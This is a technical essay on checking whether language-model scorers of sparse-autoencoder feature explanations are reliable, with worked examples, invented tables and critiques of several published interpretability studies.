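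Some empty answers follow the required format, so they also need their own count. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the SAEBench task, in which the scorer lists the windows it thinks are activating or answers "None". Four of the 14 windows come from activating text, so "None" can be parsed but is never fully correct. A scorer that always answered "None" would have no format failures.

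#### 2. The confusion table

If a scorer answers "yes" to a share $s$ of all passages, its balanced accuracy can't exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \min(s,\, 1 - s)$$

A scorer that accepts 90% of passages can reach 0.60 at most, however good the explanations are. If it accepts that many for only one feature, the explanation may be the cause, since even a careful reader would accept almost any passage as matching "common English words". If it does so for most features, the scorer or its prompt is the more likely cause.

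*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both of these checks on real SAE features. The researchers had several models rate whether a text expresses a feature's description not at all, partly or clearly, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The table gives percentages.

| Rater | Valid ratings | Agreement on "not at all" | Agreement on "clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8 | 63.8 | 20.9 |
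| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.2 | 77.4 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | 88.3 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.6 | 93.4 | 79.3 |

The 1B model fails both checks. The 3B model is clearly worse than the 8B one but still usable for some purposes. GPT-4o mini is stricter than Llama 8B, so it wrongly accepts fewer texts but misses more clear matches. A single accuracy figure would hide that difference. GPT-4o is only a reference here, and some of the disagreements with it may be its mistakes.

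#### 3. Features with known answers

A known-answer feature has a correct explanation that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. One way to get such features is to search the SAE for those with nearly all their activation on one word, then write each explanation by hand, such as "the word 'papers'".

Another source is a synthetic feature, defined by a few lines of code that mark certain tokens as active. The code could mark "stop" as active only after "don't" or "won't". The team then builds the test passages and prompts, and computes the scores, exactly as for a real feature. The set should include harder items like this one, and some of the non-activating passages should contain "stop" in other contexts.

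Because the explanation of a synthetic feature is exactly right, a perfect reader would score 1. The shrinkage formula then gives the scorer's factor directly from its score $S$:

$$k = 2S - 1$$

A scorer that gets 0.85 on hand-written explanations preserves 70% of a real gap between methods, and one that gets 0.75 preserves 50%. Below 0.75, a scorer loses more than half of the gap. The preserved shares are probably lower in practice, because real explanations are vaguer than hand-written ones.

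If known-answer features score near 0.5, which is chance, a person can answer a few batches by hand and run those answers through the same code. If correct answers also score at chance, the fault is in the code or the labels, and changing the scorer won't help.

Published findings are less suitable as known answers when the test includes an explainer, because the explainer may have memorised them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 repeat six published analyses of what particular model components do. They found evidence that it had memorised at least one of the analyses.

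#### 4. Shuffled explanations

When a method already scores near chance, shuffling its explanations reveals little because the score can barely fall. The control should then use the known-answer features instead. If there are 20 of them and their shuffled scores vary as much as Paulo and colleagues found for random explanations, the average after shuffling should be between about 0.46 and 0.54. A higher average suggests that the scorer is using something other than the explanation.

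Shuffling explanations at random can also be too easy a test, because most features will get an explanation of something unrelated. A harder version gives each feature the explanation of a similar one. If "stop after don't or won't" scores no better than "the word 'stop'", the scorer responds to the topic but not the condition.

#### 5. The best explanation-free rule

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and shuffling lowers it to that rule's level or below. The team should choose the rules in advance, because the best of many rules will look good partly by luck.

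Failing this step doesn't prove that the scorer used the cue. The scorers on Neuronpedia did worse than the middle-token rule but showed no sign of following it. The remedy is to rebuild the test items, since a better scorer would face the same problem.

#### 6. A stronger scorer

The stronger scorer should grade a random sample of features from every method, on the same passages and without seeing the first scorer's answers. A few dozen features are enough to detect a large failure, but checking whether a gap of 0.03 between two methods remains under the stronger scorer takes about 340 features per method, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.14.

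*C2R* (2026) tests a change to SAE training and finds no significant effect on interpretability. GPT-5-mini scored 128 features per SAE, and GPT-5 then rescored them. The paper concludes that the rankings are consistent because the two sets of scores had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94 within each method. These correlations show that the two models agree about individual features, but the models could still rank the methods differently. With 128 features and the same spread as above, the study could also have missed a real gap of less than about 0.05.

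Other papers report how often two judges make the same pass/fail decision. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests an agent that explains SAE features, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged the same evidence for 250 features without seeing the original scores. The two agreed on 87.1% of decisions about a feature's effect on the model's output and on 80.4% for a separate "functional" score. Such figures are hard to interpret without the pass rate, because two judges that each passed 80% of explanations at random would still agree 68% of the time.

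#### 7. Human judgement

People should judge whether the explanation fits each passage on which the two scorers disagree, without seeing either scorer's answer. They should not judge whether the feature is active on the passage. If they side with the stronger scorer, the weaker one misapplied the explanation. If they can't agree with each other, the explanation is probably too vague for anyone to apply. With 100 disagreements, people who answered at random would side with the stronger scorer in about 40 to 60 cases, so the count should be above 60 before the weaker scorer is blamed. People should also judge a few passages on which the scorers agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

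Overall agreement with people can be misleading when one answer is rare. In *C2R*, GPT-5-mini matched people 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes/no answers, and people and the model gave "yes" equally often, the rarer answer made up about 5.5% of the total. A scorer that always gave the more common answer would then have matched people about 94.5% of the time.

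### Crossing two explainers with two scorers

Rescoring can show that a scorer is weak. To check whether a weak explainer is also part of the problem, a team can use a crossed design, in which a weak and a strong explainer each describe the same features, and a weak and a strong scorer each grade both sets of explanations on the same passages. The invented scores below show five possible results.

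| Weak explainer, weak scorer | Weak explainer, strong scorer | Strong explainer, weak scorer | Strong explainer, strong scorer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | The scorer was the problem |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 | The explainer was the problem |
| 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Both were, and the weak scorer hid most of the difference between explainers |
| 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.86 | The weak scorer reversed the order |
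| 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | The features, the test or the code may be at fault |

A team that upgraded both models at once would see only the first and last scores in each row, so it could hardly tell the first two rows apart.

The design also tests the simple shrinkage model, which predicts that a stronger scorer multiplies the distance from chance by the same number for both explainers. The third row fits this prediction, with the distance growing from 0.03 to 0.10 for one explainer and from 0.06 to 0.20 for the other. In the fourth row, the distance grows by half for the weak explainer and triples for the strong one. The weak scorer must therefore have been worse at using explanations in the strong explainer's style, and no single correction factor would fix its scores.

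When all four scores are low, the design can't identify the cause. Known-answer features are needed to show whether the test works at all.

### An invented case

Suppose that a team tries a new way of writing explanations on 100 features, and a small scorer gives them an average of 0.52. The share of missing answers is negligible. The team rescores the same explanations with a strong scorer, and also gives the strong scorer 20 synthetic features with hand-written explanations. Three of the possible results are:

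| New method, strong scorer | Known-answer features, strong scorer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.85 | The small scorer failed |
| 0.53 | 0.85 | The method failed |
| 0.53 | 0.51 | Nothing can be concluded about the method |

In the first case, the explanations contain plenty of information that the small scorer couldn't use. The strong scorer's factor is 0.70, so a perfect reader would score about 0.90 using these explanations. The team should also run the small scorer on the known-answer features. If it scores 0.80 on those, it can handle simple explanations but not these.

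In the second case, the strong scorer can do the task, and correcting for its factor raises the method's score only to 0.54, so the explanations are barely better than random ones. The team can check whether the features are the problem by writing explanations for some of them by hand. If these score 0.75, the features are fine and the new method describes them badly.

In the third case, the strong scorer fails even when the explanations are exactly right. For example, the code may have shuffled the passages without shuffling the labels. The team has to repair the test before it can tell whether the method works.

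Real results may fall between these cases. If the strong scorer gives the method 0.64 and the known-answer features 0.85, a perfect reader would give the method about 0.70. In that case, the small scorer failed, but the method is also mediocre.

### An audit of 100 zero scores

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes a check of this kind on real outputs. GPT-4.1-mini graded, from 0 to 1, how similar the trained explainers' descriptions were to the features' Neuronpedia labels. The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that scored 0 to find out why.

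| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor reference label | 43.5% |
| Genuine explainer error | 27% |
| Very rare activation | 18% |
| Judge error | 11% |

The paper's text gives 27.7% for genuine explainer errors, while its chart caption gives 27%. Neither 27.7% nor 43.5% is possible with exactly 100 cases, but 101 cases, divided into 44, 28, 18 and 11, would give almost exactly the published figures.

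One feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label is about technical terms related to computation, while the trained explainer described it as responding to phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. This correct description got a zero because it didn't match the incorrect label. The labels also had a lower average simulation score (0.433) than the best trained explainer (0.456), which suggests that they are imperfect.

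The 27% figure for explainer errors is too low because it excludes features active on less than 0.001% of tokens. The paper also counts these as explainer errors, but treats them separately because they offer too few examples to learn from. Together, the two groups make up about 45% of the zeros. In the remaining 55%, the fault was in the label or the judge.

Detection and fuzzing don't use reference labels, so the largest source of error in this audit wouldn't affect them. The 11% for judge error doesn't apply to them either, because comparing two short descriptions is a different task from predicting activations. The researchers looked only at zeros, so they could find scores that were too low but not scores that were too high. To tell whether the judge was harsh overall, they would also have to audit a sample of high scores.

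A separate check compared the judge with a person on 100 pairs of descriptions. The two chose the same winner, or both called a tie, in 64% of pairs, and chose opposite winners in 3%. In most of the remaining pairs, one must have called a tie while the other picked a winner.

### When human experts score below the machines

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 Gemma 2 2B features from the delphi pipeline, an agent that could run experiments, and human interpretability researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine explanations and scored all three sets.

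| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.676 |
| Agent | 0.809 | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.816 |
| delphi | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

The humans averaged 68% over all three tests, much lower than the machines' 82% and 84%. The post's summary instead compares those machine averages with 58% for the humans, which is only their detection score.

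The experts' explanations may be worse. The experts could test prompts and change the feature's activation inside the model, but they could still get the explanation wrong. Haklay and colleagues checked a component that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples. If the experts made similar mistakes about SAE features, low scores would be correct.

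In one published example, however, a bad explanation can't easily account for the low score. Delphi's explanation of a feature was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 0.975 on detection. The human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 0.59. Any passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the human one, so a perfect reader using the human explanation would accept at least as many activating passages. If the score is balanced accuracy, that reader would score 0.59 only if they also accepted at least 77% of the non-activating passages. So many of those passages are very unlikely to have contained "thus far" or "to date", so the scorer must have misapplied the explanation, or something went wrong with its replies.

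The pattern across features also points towards the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the features by how much of their activation falls on the single most common token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Human average | delphi average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.195 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 0.702 | 0.872 | 0.170 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 0.670 | 0.776 | 0.106 |
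| Below 0.1 | 5 | 0.595 | 0.762 | 0.167 |

They write that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse. But for humans and delphi, the gap is largest on features dominated by one token, which experts should find easiest to explain. Most groups have only five features, so this is suggestive at best.

A different problem affects features that are best explained by what they make the model produce. The human explanation of one such feature, that it anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 0.55 on detection, while delphi's description of the input text scored 0.855. The human explanation may be correct but, as with the feature that promotes "she" and "her", it is hard to apply in detection. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are of this kind. If the human explanation scored lower by the same amount for all of them, these features would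 account for about a sixth of the detection gap.

An explanation can be on the right topic and still get the conditions wrong, so the nearly equal embedding scores don't show whether the method or the scorer failed. Paulo and colleagues' results are more informative. With Llama 70B as the scorer, human explanations did as well as machine ones on detection and fuzzing, so language-model scorers don't penalise human writing in general. The experts in the newer study had a stricter brief, which required them to cover edge cases, boundaries and effects on output, and Haiku may have handled those qualifications badly.

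The evidence therefore favours the view that the scorer does better with short, broad descriptions, though it doesn't show how much of the gap this explains. Parkhamchuk and Payne instead take the human explanations' low scores as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features sets a ceiling. But if the human explanations are better, as they also argue, the low scores show that the test fails to measure the improvement, not that improvement is impossible.

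Rescoring would help to settle this. Running detection with a stronger model on all 81 explanations, with 100 passages each, would have cost only about $4.50 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 prices. The researchers could also remove the qualifications from the human explanations and score them again with Haiku. If the scores rose sharply, the qualifications had been lowering them, although people would still have to judge whether the qualifications were correct.

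### What the published checks leave out

Several papers offer tests for interpretability scores, but most of these tests assume that the scorer works.

The *FADE* framework of Puri and colleagues looks for the reason why a description doesn't match a feature. It combines four measurements:

- Clarity: whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
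- Responsiveness: whether natural texts that express the description activate it more than texts that don't.
- Purity: whether the feature's strong activations are limited to texts that express the description.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the feature's activation makes the subject model produce more text about the described concept.

A feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". The description scored low on clarity because texts about belts rarely contain the expression. It scored high on responsiveness and purity because the natural texts that activated the feature did mention a belt. Together, these scores show that the description is too broad, which a single score could not show.

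But one language model writes the texts for clarity and supplies the ratings for the other three. If it writes poor texts, clarity falls, and if it rates texts badly, the other measurements become unreliable. A weak model can therefore make a good description look bad in several ways at once. Clarity and responsiveness also use an absolute value, which is equivalent to

$$|2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$$

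when there are no ties. If the model swapped the meanings of its highest and lowest ratings, responsiveness would stay exactly the same, whereas a detection score would fall below 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues test the formula that turns answers into a score. They add false labels in one test and, in the other, remove half of the correct labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The score should drop in both. Of the 18 formulas, only correlation with uniform sampling, cosine similarity, F1 and two related measures passed both tests. Balanced accuracy dropped on 99% of units when labels were removed, but on only 54% when false labels were added.

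These tests use true labels in place of a scorer's answers, so a formula can pass them and still produce a meaningless number when the scorer is bad. A team could adapt another experiment from the same work, which checks whether correct explanations score higher than incorrect ones for units with known functions. If they score higher with true labels but not with the scorer's answers, the failure comes from the scorer.

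Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check, in which a team repeats the evaluation while changing one part of the pipeline, by default the random draw of examples. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and lists of the top features should overlap at least twice as much as random lists would. The check tests repeatability well, but it can't identify a bad scorer. A scorer that ignores the explanation's content and accepts any technical-looking text may still pass, because it may give each feature a very stable score. A weak scorer that uses the explanations may fail because its errors hide the real differences between features.

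Their Minimum Reporting Checklist covers the corpus, the sampling of examples, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It has no entry for the scorer, although they acknowledge that the scorer can influence the results. A useful entry would give the scorer's name, version and compression, its prompt, and the number of passages per call. It would also give the share of unreadable answers and the rule for handling them, the share of "yes" answers for each class, and the scores on known-answer features and shuffled explanations. Publishing the raw replies would let other researchers recompute the score under a different rule or find a parsing fault that the original team missed.
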